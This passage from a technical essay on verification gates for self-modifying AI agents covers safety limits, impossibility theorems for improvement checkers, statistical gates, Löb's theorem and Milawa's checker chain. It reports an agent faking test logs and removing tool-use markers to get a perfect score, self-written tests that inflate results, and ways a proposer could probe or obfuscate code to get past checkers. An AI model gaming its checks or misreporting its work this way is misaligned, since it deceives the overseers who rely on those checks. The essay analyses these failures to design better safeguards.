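Luo and colleagues recommend separate control of emergency stops, limits on the robot's workspace and the approval of new versions. The part that proposes changes should get only the file, network, tool and movement permissions that its current experiment needs. They also warn that a change elsewhere can make a safeguard obsolete. For example, a monitor might allow any speed command between −1 and 1, where 1 means 0.5 m/s. If retraining changes the scale so that 1 means 0.8 m/s, the monitor will allow commands that are too fast. The monitor should check the physical speed after the conversion, as the braking rule does.

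Most of the safeguards in the review have been tested only narrowly, and Luo and colleagues treat whether the safeguards stay valid over many generations of a self-revising robot as an open problem. The braking proof is stronger because it holds for any controller, but it still depends on assumptions about the vehicle and the road.

### A software agent and its fallback

The braking proof depends on a baseline that can always make the vehicle safe, a correct model of how the vehicle moves, and harm that shows up in the measurements. For an agent that can edit files, use the network and send messages, these conditions hold for some actions but not others.

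Spending limits work like the braking rule. Suppose an agent may spend £500 a day, has spent £430, and has open orders that could cost another £50. The open orders are like the stopping distance, because they will go through even if the agent stops now. The next purchase can therefore cost at most £20. If every purchase passes through payment code that the agent can't change, the limit holds however the agent modifies itself.

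Files are also fairly easy to protect, because the system can take a snapshot before the agent starts and restore it if something goes wrong. But restoring the files doesn't undo what people or other programs have done with them in the meantime. The problem is more obvious with robots, since rolling back software doesn't repair a crushed object or a damaged gripper.

Stopping the agent isn't always a safe fallback. If it stops halfway through moving a customer database, half the records may be on each server. The designer can avoid this with a transaction, which makes all the changes take effect together or not at all.

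Nobody can take back a sent message, so any check has to happen before the message leaves. An outbox that holds each message for ten minutes gives a person or a program time to cancel it, but this helps only if they can tell which messages to cancel.

### Knowing what an action will do

Even a simple model can be wrong enough to cause a crash. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the vehicle at only 4 m/s² instead of 5, the vehicle that followed the rule can hit the wall at 9 m/s. Luo and colleagues describe a further problem with learned models in PlayWorld, where a robot practised inside such a model of its surroundings. After long training, the predicted reward kept rising while success on real hardware fell, because the robot had adapted to small errors in the model. A switch that relies on a learned model could fail in the same way if the controller behind it keeps training against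 that model.

For a software agent, the model has to include how other programs respond to the agent's actions. An agent may have permission to write only under /work/, but if a scheduled job runs every script in /work/jobs with full permissions, the agent can do anything that job can. Reading a web page can also have side effects. The requested address can carry a stolen password to the server's owner, and some links cancel a subscription or approve a payment when opened.

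Designers can simplify an agent's surroundings until their model of those surroundings is accurate, which vehicle makers can't do. An agent in a virtual machine with no network connection and no shared folders can affect little outside that machine, assuming the isolation works. Each connection the designer adds makes the agent more useful but its surroundings harder to model correctly. For a server that someone else runs, the only sound assumption may be that a request could have any effect the server's owner allows.

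### Harm in a permitted message

A collision depends only on the vehicle's position, so a switch that measures speed and distance can predict it. But the harm a message does may depend on facts that aren't in its text. Suppose the agent writes to a colleague, "The backup has finished, so you can wipe the old disk." The recipient, length and attachments may all pass the boundary's checks, but if the backup failed, the colleague could wipe the only copy of the data.

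A second language model could read outgoing messages and block those that look harmful. It might catch many, but it wouldn't prove that the rest are harmless, and it may make the same mistakes as the agent. The designer could also allow only message templates filled in from trusted logs. That would work for backup reports but would rule out most of what people want an agent to write.

The FAA has a rule for a similar problem, user-modifiable software that shows pilots unapproved information. A component that the user can't modify should generally label the information as advisory. Pilots should be able to check it against another source on the aircraft, and the software should not display anything that could cause more than a minor failure if misleading. Under a similar rule, the agent's colleague would have to confirm the backup before wiping the disk.

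People may stop checking an agent's messages once it has been right a hundred times. The designer can make the check automatic by building it into the tool that wipes disks. If the tool checks the backup log and runs only if the backup succeeded, a false message from the agent about the backup can no longer cause the loss. This works when the harm requires a tool the designer controls. It doesn't help if the message itself does the damage, for example by revealing a secret or persuading someone to make a bad decision.

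## Testing the gate against repeated proposals from a system that can study it

An agent whose patch fails can submit another, and it can learn something about the gate from every verdict. If the agent can read the gate's code, it can also test patches on its own copy until one passes. So the designer has to ask what the gate guarantees when the agent has unlimited attempts and knows exactly how the gate works.

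In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove several results about gates meant to recognise improvements. They treat an agent as a program and give it a deliberately simple score, J. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when run on the input 0, and 0 otherwise. Replacing the old program p with a new program q is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). The gate V must always halt, and V(p, q) = 1 means it accepts the replacement.

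### A candidate that runs the gate on itself

Their Theorem 1 is that no gate accepts every improvement and nothing else. To prove it, let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. The proposer submits this program as q:

```
verdict = V(p, q)
if verdict == 1:
    output 0
else:
    output 1
```

The program needs its own text to run the gate on itself. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computable functions, guarantees that such a program exists. The first line finishes because the gate always halts, which leaves two cases:

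- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate is not sound.
- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is close to Rice's, but their proof also constructs the candidate that defeats the gate.

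A program q that is good if rejected and bad if accepted can do harm only if the gate accepts it. A sound gate has to reject q, so it only misses an improvement. That loss is small here because, once rejected, q does the same as a one-line program that outputs 1, which the proposer could submit instead.

The same is true of safety properties. Suppose a patch runs an unlisted tool if the gate accepts it and does useful work if the gate rejects it. A sound checker can't accept the patch, because accepting it would make the patch violate the property. The proposer can get the useful work accepted by submitting a patch that does only that work.

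### Searching, randomising and hiding

Theorem 2 also rules out a weaker gate, one that receives the code of a program listing the proposer's candidates and only has to return one improvement if the list contains any. The proof uses a list with one real candidate, q, followed by endless copies of p. When run, q applies the gate to this list, outputs 0 if the gate returns q, and outputs 1 otherwise. A sound gate can't return q, because q would then output 0 and not be an improvement. It can't return p either, because p is no better than itself. It therefore returns nothing, so q outputs 1 and is an improvement that the gate missed.

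Randomising the gate doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always halts, and gives the wrong verdict with probability at most 1/3. A deterministic program could go through every possible sequence of coin flips, add up the probabilities of those that lead to acceptance, and accept if the total is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which Theorem 1 rules out.

If the designer hides the gate's code, the proposer can't write the first line of q. But q still exists, so it remains false that the gate is right about every candidate. Hiding stops only proposers who can't work out what the gate does, and they can learn a lot from verdicts, reviewers' comments and leaked logs. It may still make successful attacks rarer. (The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a computable procedure. They also give no reason to think that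 the person will be right.)

### What a proof-checking gate misses

A gate can instead accept only candidates that come with a proof of improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design proposed in 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility.

Such a gate is sound if its proof system is, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many improvements. Suppose it missed only finitely many, and let q₁ be a program that immediately outputs 1. Replacing a program p with q₁ is an improvement exactly when p never outputs 1. To find out whether it does, one could run p while checking every possible proof that q₁ improves on it. Except for finitely many programs p, which one could list in advance, either p would eventually output 1 or the gate would accept a proof. This would settle a question as hard as the halting problem,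 which is impossible.

The argument relies on old programs that run forever but can't be proved to. In practice, the designer usually knows how the current agent performs. If p is already known to score 0, a record of q producing a 1 proves that q is better, so the gate can accept every improvement over p. Safety properties are harder because they must be proved of the new program, and no finite run can confirm that a patch never runs an unlisted tool.

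### Bounded evaluation and drift

Theorem 3 restores both guarantees by limiting what the gate measures. The bounded score J_T(p) is 1 if p outputs 1 within T steps and 0 otherwise. The gate considers at most B candidates, limits the time for producing each one, and runs each for T steps. It returns the first candidate with a higher bounded score than the old program. Any program it returns is therefore an improvement by this score, and it finds an improvement whenever at least one of the B candidates is produced in time and scores higher than the old program.

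The self-referential trick fails because the gate takes more than T steps to run all its simulations. If q runs the gate inside itself, it runs out of time before it outputs anything, so it scores 0.

The guarantee covers only the bounded score, and Moser and colleagues show that the true score can fall while the bounded score rises. Suppose there are six tasks with a time limit. The bounded score counts the tasks that an agent solves in time, and the true score counts all the tasks it eventually solves. The original agent solves all six, but too slowly. Each update then makes one task fast and breaks another:

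| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 1 to 6 | None | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 2 to 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 5 and 6 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 1 to 3 | None | 4 to 6 | 3 | 3 |

Every update meets the gate's acceptance criterion, and nobody has tried to trick the gate. A rule against breaking tasks that used to pass wouldn't help, because the gate had already scored task 6 as a failure for the original version. A longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with one. They leave open how fast the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of these longer evaluations.

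### Small losses that add up

The property "never runs an unlisted tool" is absolute because it refers to only one version of the agent. If the gate proves it again for each new version, the thousandth version has the same guarantee as the first.

"At most 0.001 worse than the previous version" is a relative property, and its guarantee weakens with every change. After 1,000 accepted changes, the total loss may be 1, the full range of a scale from 0 to 1. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) mentions that researchers who study updates to medical software call this kind of decline "bio-creep".

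The simplest remedy is to compare every version with the same fixed reference, so that the total loss never exceeds 0.001. Exact agreement is safe without a fixed reference, because if version 2 agrees exactly with version 1 on some set of inputs, and version 3 agrees exactly with version 2 on the same set, version 3 also agrees with version 1 there.

A gate can also require a minimum gain instead of allowing a small loss. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) analyses such a rule for systems that learn from data. The rule requires a new version to beat the old one on validation data by a fixed margin, after allowing for measurement error. With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error rate by at least that margin. If the error rate starts at 30 per cent, the lowest possible rate is 10 per cent and the margin is one percentage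 point, the gate can accept at most 20 changes.

The proposer might eventually find a model that fits the validation examples by luck, so the rule also limits the capacity of the family of models the proposer may reach. Capacity is the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. The limit must cover the whole family rather than each version separately, because any single fixed classifier has a capacity of zero, while the collection of all classifiers has unlimited capacity. Wang and colleagues prove that guarantees of this kind, which apply to any distribution of data, still hold after self-modification exactly when the whole family of models the system can reach has finite capacity. Once the designer has fixed such a family, the gate can reuse the same validation data for any number of proposals.

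This requires a large allowance for measurement error, roughly the square root of the ratio of capacity to the number of examples. With a capacity of 100 and 10,000 examples, the allowance is about 10 percentage points, ignoring constant factors. The rule counts it twice, so a new version would have to beat the old one by more than 20 points. With a million examples, it would have to win by 2 points plus the margin. The models behind current agents have far higher capacities, so the rule would reject almost any realistic update to them.

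### Code written to confuse the analyser

A proposer that has studied a static analyser can write code that the analyser handles badly. Suppose an array has ten elements, numbered 0 to 9, and x is between 0 and 5:

```
i = x - x + 5
t[i] = 0
```

The program always writes to element 5. Interval analysis puts x − x in [−5, 5] and i in [0, 10]. That range includes element 10, which doesn't exist, so the analyser raises a false alarm. If the proposer changes the 5 to 12, the program always writes outside the array. The analyser then puts i in [7, 17], which includes the real value, 12, so it raises an alarm again. However the proposer disguises the 12, a sound analysis always computes a range that includes the value the program uses.

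Software companies use obfuscation to protect their code from people who want to analyse it. Giacobazzi, Mastroeni and Dalla Preda (2017), in *Maximal incompleteness as obfuscation potency*, describe obfuscation as making the analyser's abstract domain incomplete for the program, which makes the result of the analysis imprecise. *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025) explains that this result is still valid.

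Any useful analyser can be made imprecise. Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues (2020) show in *Abstract Extensionality* that, for any non-trivial domain, the programs that make the analysis imprecise form a Turing-complete class, so they can express any computation. Giacobazzi and Mastroeni describe in *Property-driven code obfuscations* an obfuscator that can foil any given abstract interpreter.

A proposer that foils the analyser in a sound gate only gets its proposal rejected, whereas a company protecting its code would count foiling the analyser as a success. By contrast, a good disguise can get a harmful program past a virus scanner that looks for known patterns or a language model that reviews patches.

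Confusing code can still cause trouble indirectly. It may make the analysis very slow, so the gate needs a time limit and should treat a timeout as a rejection. It may also produce many false alarms, which staff may be tempted to waive.

### What repeated attempts can still find

A sound checker's guarantee is as good after a million attempts as after one, but it covers only the stated property and assumptions. A persistent proposer can still get a harmful patch accepted in three ways:

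- **A bug in the checker.** A proposer that submits thousands of variants is in effect testing the checker for bugs, like the forged certificates that fooled an eBPF proof checker. A bug that works once may work for every later patch.
- **A wrong model of the machine.** The proposer can exploit any difference from the real one, as the neural networks that detect the order of additions do.
- **A harm that the property doesn't mention.** For example, a proposer that is rewarded for speed may remove a useful safety check because it takes time.

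Limiting the number of submissions slows the proposer's search for gaps in the gate. Keeping every rejected patch also helps, because a series of similar failures may show what the proposer is trying to do.

Repetition is more dangerous for a gate that isn't sound. If each harmful patch has a 0.1 per cent chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 1,000 passes is

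1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 per cent.

A proposer that learns from its failures may do better than that.

### Tests that the agent writes for itself

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that play Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model could edit both the program and the tests used to judge it. The researchers then measured the final program in 30 hidden games with slightly different dynamics, such as actions that sometimes repeat.

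The experiment covered seven models and five games. In all 35 combinations, the program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests. In the hidden games, 15 of the 35 programs scored below the random-play reference. GPT-5.5's programs got perfect scores on its own tests for every game, but its Seaquest program scored 0 in the hidden game, compared with 68 for random play. The altered dynamics probably explain part of the gap, since an honest tester wouldn't have known about them either, but they seem less likely to explain scores worse than random play.

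Rules about the tests didn't solve the problem. In one version of the experiment, the models could change their tests only by making them stricter, and in another, each new program had to beat a trivial one. On the game Breakout, each rule lowered the average score for four of the six models that Guo and colleagues compared.

The paper's alternative, SEAL, adds an audit that the model can't see or edit. The audit runs the current program and the proposed one on hidden games, and rejects the new program if it does clearly worse. The model receives only a pass or fail result. On Breakout, SEAL raised the average score for all six models, with Gemini-3-Flash rising from 7.9 to 30.0. When the models also received the audit's scores, the average was lower for five of them and the same for the other. Each average comes from only three runs, some of which differed widely.

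In a separate comparison, four models had the same number of proposals under every condition. They averaged 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with a gate that used their own tests, and 15.4 with SEAL. Much of the benefit may therefore come from rejecting bad changes, even with imperfect tests, rather than from hiding the audit.

However, self-written tests have limits. Guo and colleagues prove that a gate's rates of false acceptance and false rejection add up to at least 1 − d, where d is the most that the probability of any event in the gate's evidence differs between good changes and bad ones. If d is 0.1, the two error rates total at least 90 per cent, however the gate uses the evidence. An outside audit helps by providing evidence that differs more between good and bad changes.

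SEAL's audit can be wrong too. One accepted change raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the true score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The rule also compares each program with the one before it and allows a small loss, so with an allowance of 5 per cent, 20 accepted changes could lower the score by 64 per cent. Comparing each program with the best one so far would prevent these losses from compounding.

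### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with benchmark scores because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. Their system starts with one coding agent and builds an archive of modified versions. In each round, it picks a version from the archive, has that version edit its own Python code, and tests the result on 10 tasks. Versions that pass are tested on 50 more, and the best ones on 200 in total. Every version that can still edit code stays in the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

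On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks after 80 rounds, up from 20 per cent. The underlying language model stayed the same.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that sometimes wrote logs of tests it had never run. It later read such a log and wrongly concluded that its changes had passed. The researchers therefore ran the system again and scored each version on how well it avoided faking tool use. The agent's code recorded a special marker whenever a tool really ran. A scoring function, which the agent couldn't see while editing its code, searched the model's own text for copies of these markers.

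In 150 rounds, one version reached 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the problem, for example by deleting fake tool calls from the model's text. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The scoring function then detected no copied markers, although the model could still fake tool use.

Zhang and colleagues found that such cheating was less frequent when the agent could not see the scoring function, but the version with the perfect score cheated anyway. A gate that picked the highest score would have chosen that version over the one that did not cheat. People caught the cheating because the system kept a record of every change.

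The markers were easy to remove because the agent could edit the code that recorded them. A designer could put that code where the agent can't edit it and have the gate reject any patch that would change it. Checking that a patch leaves the logging code alone is much easier than checking that the patch stops the model from faking tool use.

### A budget for errors

The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues also uses measurements instead of proofs, but it limits the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. Testing each change at the usual 5 per cent level doesn't achieve this. If 40 proposals are worthless and the tests are independent, the chance of accepting at least one can reach 87 per cent.

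Wu and colleagues set a total error budget δ and divide it among the tests. One of their schedules gives test number k an error level of

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1)).

These levels add up to δ, because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and every term after the first 1 cancels. With a budget of δ = 5 per cent, the first test gets 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 per cent and the tenth 0.045 per cent. The chance of at least one wrong acceptance is no more than the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most δ however many changes the proposer submits. Failed attempts also use up the budget, and restarting the system must not reset the count.

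The proposer can use everything it learned from earlier tests, as long as the gate freezes the candidate before drawing new test data. The proposer must also be unable to change the evaluator, the data or the record of the budget.

In one simulation, the system chose settings for a program that computes integrals. A quick screen on eight samples accepted at least one non-improvement in 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted none in any run, which puts the true rate of such runs below about 0.2 per cent. It needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations and raised the final success rate only from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent. A fixed 5 per cent test for each change also made no errors in this simulation and used slightly fewer evaluations.

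The two methods differed in four other simulated settings. Wrong acceptances occurred in 0.15 to 0.20 per cent of runs with the budget, compared with 3.35 to 3.95 per cent with the fixed level. But nearly all the wrong acceptances the budget prevented were of changes with no effect, and its stricter tests also rejected more of the useful changes. Runs with the budget ended with lower scores in all four settings.

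Wu and colleagues also tried the method on a real image classifier, comparing each new version with the current one on 25,000 randomly drawn images. The gate accepted the first new version, which was right on 3,941 images that the current version got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the current version got right. The second had looked 0.4 percentage points better during development, but the gate rejected it because the corresponding counts were 401 and 405. These results show the procedure working, but two decisions can't confirm its error rate.

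Small improvements take a lot of evidence to confirm. By one of their formulas, about 236,000 comparisons are enough to give the first proposal a 90 per cent chance of acceptance if its true gain is one percentage point. The hundredth proposal would need about 503,000, because it is tested at a much lower error level. Halving the gain quadruples the number of comparisons needed. The classifiers in Scrivens's calculation had to reject nearly all safe updates because they had a fixed amount of information about each one, whereas this gate can collect more data if someone provides the resources.

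### When statistical evidence is good enough

A designer who accepted only proofs would have to reject every change whose benefit depends on how a language model behaves, including most changes to prompts and weights. Many of those changes are useful, and a good test is better evidence than an agent's own opinion of its work.

Like proof, statistical evidence doesn't require trust in the proposer. If the gate freezes the candidate and then draws test cases the same way real tasks arise, the measured error rate is valid no matter who wrote the candidate. But the candidate must not be able to tell a test from real use, and future tasks must resemble past ones. Both conditions are harder to ensure than the correctness of a proof checker.

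Tests are weakest for rare harms. If an agent passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. An agent that does 100,000 tasks a day could still fail almost 100 times a day. A harmful action that depends on one particular phrase will probably never appear in the tests. Wu and colleagues likewise say their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses.

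So it makes sense to use proofs to rule out actions that must never happen and statistics to judge whether a change is useful. For example, a statistical test can estimate whether the agent completes more tasks with a new prompt it has proposed. If the test is wrong, the agent may perform worse, but it still can't get past a confirmation step built into the deletion tool.

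## Changing the checker itself

While the checker stays the same, the gate can work with an untrusted proposer, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. But suppose the checker takes an hour per patch and the agent submits a faster version. If the new version has a bug that lets some unsafe patches through, every later acceptance is in doubt. Running both versions on old patches may not reveal the bug, since it may affect only patches that nobody has written yet.

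### How aviation approves an analyser

In aviation, an analyser has no say in its own replacement. People decide, following DO-330, a standard for software tools that accompanies DO-178C. According to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, a tool needs qualification under DO-330 if developers use its output to meet a DO-178C objective without verifying that output. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that the required level depends on how developers use the tool. TQL-1 is the strictest level. For the most critical software, the levels are:

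| Use of the tool | Level |
|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the flight software | TQL-1 |
| It checks the software, and its results also justify leaving out other checks | TQL-4 |
| It checks the software, and its results count only towards that check | TQL-5 |

An analyser like Astrée would need TQL-5 if a manufacturer used its results only as evidence that there are no run-time errors. It would need TQL-4 if the manufacturer also used them to justify skipping some other kind of verification.

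At TQL-5, the user writes down what the tool has to do, checks whether those requirements are complete, and tests the tool against them in the environment where it will run. TQL-4 adds a description of everything the tool does, more detail about its architecture, and verification that the tool matches its description. Both levels require much less than a proof that the analyser is sound. Qualification applies to one system at a time, and even a workstation upgrade can require renewing it.

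NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* reports that tools based on formal methods had rarely been qualified, so NASA paid for a study that simulated qualifying two of them, including CodeHawk, which uses abstract interpretation. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) investigates an alternative in which the tool produces a proof certificate and only the program that checks certificates needs to be qualified. Developers could then improve the main tool without a new qualification.

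These procedures suit tools that change occasionally. An agent might propose changes to its checker every day, so a designer may want the gate to approve some of them without human review.

### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine is the best-known design for a system that approves changes to any part of its own code. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an initial program with two parts, one that acts in the world and one that searches for proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its initial program, what is known about its environment, and a utility function, such as expected total reward over its remaining lifetime.

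The proof searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the machine's software, together with a proof that running it now gives higher utility than leaving the software alone. When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the rewriting program. The rewrite may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

If the machine left its software alone, it would keep searching for other rewrites, so the proof has to show that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

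The initial searcher can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, none of which can add an incorrect theorem. A rewrite could remove this safeguard, and then the only protection would be the earlier proof that the rewrite was useful. The machine has to ignore improvements that it can't prove useful. These may include a new proof searcher that follows the same rules as the old one, if the new searcher's value depends on its future proofs being correct.

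### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, and suppose T includes basic arithmetic. Löb's theorem says:

If T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A.

T can prove "if T proves A, then A" only for statements A that it can prove anyway, even though the conditional means only that T's proof of A can be relied on.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

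1. Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A".
2. Add "not A" to T as an axiom and call the new theory T′. Since T′ proves "not A", it also proves that T does not prove A.
3. If T does not prove A, adding "not A" to T can't cause a contradiction. T′ can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must be inconsistent.
5. Adding "not A" to T therefore does cause a contradiction, which means that T proves A.

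*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) showed why this matters for self-modification. The paper studied "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents, which do the same in turn. The difficulty it found is known as the Löbian obstacle.

To see how it affects a gate, suppose the gate accepts a modification m only if T proves that m is safe. The agent proposes a new gate that applies the same rule but runs faster. The new gate is safe only if everything it will accept is safe. From the new gate's code, T can prove

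if the new gate accepts m, then T proves that m is safe.

To conclude that m really is safe, T also needs

if T proves that m is safe, then m is safe.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for modifications that it can already prove safe. If T proved it for every m, it would prove every modification safe, including one that deletes the gate. The current gate also can't check the modifications one by one, because it has no list of the ones the agent will submit later. It therefore has to reject a new gate that follows the same rule.

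Limiting the length of proofs doesn't automatically help, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners with limited resources.

### Ways around the obstacle

A designer can use a chain of theories in which T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ is T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A gate that uses T₁₀ can approve one that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten replacements, the gate is down to T₀ and can't approve another of the same kind. Each new gate also has weaker axioms than the one before, which is the opposite of what self-improvement is meant to achieve.

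Another option is to give up proof. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent an agent from being 99 per cent confident that its successor's proofs are correct. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong but notes that he didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties. The paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before seeing its evidence. This is progress on the theory of idealised agents, but a gate that worked this way would no longer be sound. Each replacement could be a mistake, and a single mistake could affect every later decision.

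People can also use a theory stronger than T to approve the new checker, since Löb's theorem only stops T from proving its own soundness. The stronger theory can't prove its own soundness either, so people eventually have to accept some axioms without a proof that they are sound.

The most practical solution for a gate is to ask for less. The current checker doesn't need to prove that everything the new one accepts is true. It can instead prove that

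if the new checker accepts a proof of A, then there is a proof of A that the original checker would accept.

This statement is only about which proofs exist, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent T from proving it. It is obvious when the new checker is an exact copy of the original. The people who installed the original checker already had to assume that T proves only true statements. Under that assumption, if T proves the statement, then it is true, and the new checker is as trustworthy as the original.

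### Milawa's eleven checkers

Jared Davis used this method to build the theorem prover Milawa. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes its kernel, which is 1,700 lines of Lisp. The kernel starts with a simple checker that accepts only proofs written out in full, one basic logical step at a time. A command called "switch" replaces the current checker with a new one, but only if the current checker has accepted a proof of the new one's fidelity, meaning that the new checker proves nothing the original couldn't. Because every new checker must be faithful to the original, not just to the one before it, small deviations can't accumulate.

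For example, the second checker can go from "A or B" to "B or A" in one step. The original checker has to start from "A or B", introduce "not A or A", and combine the two. To justify the shortcut, Davis wrote a function that turns any full proof of "A or B" into a full proof of "B or A", then proved that the original checker always accepts the result. After that, nobody has to run the function. In *Milawa*, Moore makes the same point about the finished prover. Nobody has to generate the full proof, because Davis proved that it exists. The full proof may be far too long for any real computer to check.

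The second checker adds 26 rules like this one. The proof of its fidelity is 1.7 gigabytes, although most of the theorems are general groundwork. A similar proof for the final checker would have been too large to construct, so Davis used a series of intermediate checkers, each of which made the next proof shorter. The eleventh can treat a sequence of rewriting and case splitting as a single step.

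Davis and Myreen compare the checkers on one theorem, about the part of Milawa that evaluates expressions:

| Checker | Size of the proof (millions of memory cells) | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too large to construct | None |
| 2 | 8,289 | 8 hours 44 minutes |
| 3 | 4,310 | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| 7 | 222 | 31 minutes |
| 9 | 129 | 7 minutes |
| 11 | 27 | 3 minutes |

The gains vary from proof to proof, but here the eleventh checker is nearly 200 times as fast as the second, and it accepts only statements that the original could have accepted in principle.

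Fidelity doesn't guarantee that a new checker is useful. Davis and Myreen point out that installing a checker that accepts nothing would be perfectly safe. In a gate, such a checker would also reject every attempt to replace it. The designer should therefore run the new checker on patches that the old one accepted, and make sure people can restore the old version.

The fidelity proof is about a mathematical function, but the kernel runs a compiled version of it, and a faulty compiler could produce a checker that behaves differently. To address this, Davis and Myreen built Jitawa, a Lisp runtime with its own compiler. They used HOL4, a separate theorem prover, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel implements it correctly, and that Jitawa's 8,200 machine instructions run the kernel correctly. Together, these results show that the kernel never accepts a false statement, no matter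 how often it switches checkers.

Users still have to trust HOL4, the model of the processor, the hardware, and a small, unverified wrapper program. The extra assurance also makes checking slower. Running the full series of checkers takes five days on Jitawa, about eight times as long as on a fast ordinary Lisp system.

### Adding an abstract domain to Verasco

Milawa's method needs adjusting for a static analyser. A better analyser can accept programs that the old one would reject even with unlimited time. For example, an analyser that uses only intervals will never accept the loop that counts in twos and then divides by x − 101. Comparing the new analyser with the old one would therefore rule out more precise domains. The comparison has to be with a general proof checker, which could in principle check a proof about any program.

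One example is Verasco, an abstract interpreter that proves the absence of run-time errors in programs written in most of C, excluding recursion and dynamic memory allocation. *A formally-verified C static analyzer* describes how Verasco's developers proved the analyzer sound in Coq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Verasco also works with the verified compiler CompCert, so its guarantees carry over to the compiled program. Löb's theorem isn't a problem here, because Verasco's reasoning is much weaker than Coq's, and Coq can prove that every program Verasco accepts is free of run-time errors.

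Verasco's design lets developers add abstract domains. Suppose an agent wants to verify a loop that adds 3 to x on each pass, and proposes a domain that records whether a number is a multiple of 3. The agent would have to define which numbers each description covers, then prove in Coq that the domain's transfer functions, its join and its test for whether one description is contained in another are sound. It would also have to prove that any information the domain passes to other domains is correct.

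An obvious transfer function says that adding two multiples of 3 gives a multiple of 3. This is true of ordinary integers, but an unsigned 8-bit number returns to 0 after 255, so 255 + 3 gives 2. Coq would not accept a proof that the function is sound for such numbers. The agent could fix it by using the rule only when the interval domain shows that the sum is at most 255, and by returning "any number" otherwise. (The parity domain doesn't have this problem. Wrapping around subtracts 256, which is even, so it never changes whether a number is even or odd.)

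Once the agent has supplied these proofs, Coq can recheck the soundness theorem for the extended analyser. The theorem and its definition of a run-time error stay the same. The gate handles the change like any other patch with a certificate, as in proof-carrying code, except that the program being verified is an analyser and Coq is now the checker that has to stay fixed.

### What the gate can approve by itself

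These methods let a gate approve faster checkers, new proof shortcuts and more precise abstract domains without human approval, but not stronger axioms. For example, if T is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. A checker with "T is consistent" as an extra axiom would therefore accept a statement that the original could never accept. The axiom may well be true, but people would have to decide whether to add it. This is probably a small loss, since proofs about ordinary software rarely need unusual axioms.

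The gate also can't approve a weaker safety property. If the agent proposes an analyser that no longer counts integer overflow as a run-time error, no fidelity proof exists, because the new analyser would accept programs that violate the original property. The gate can't approve new assumptions either. An analyser that assumes arguments are at most 1,000 characters long may accept code that fails on longer ones, and only someone who knows the rest of the system can say whether the limit holds.

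Changes that make the checked property stricter are easier to handle. An analyser that checks for both run-time errors and writes to the gate's logs can pass the fidelity test, because everything it accepts still has the original property. But the test doesn't establish that the analyser checks for log writes correctly. That needs a separate proof, and people have to agree on what counts as a write to the logs.

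The agent must not be able to change the rule for replacing checkers. In Milawa, the "switch" command replaces only the function that checks proofs. The code that handles "switch" stays in place, and users can't redefine the kernel's functions.

### Does a certified system have to stop changing?

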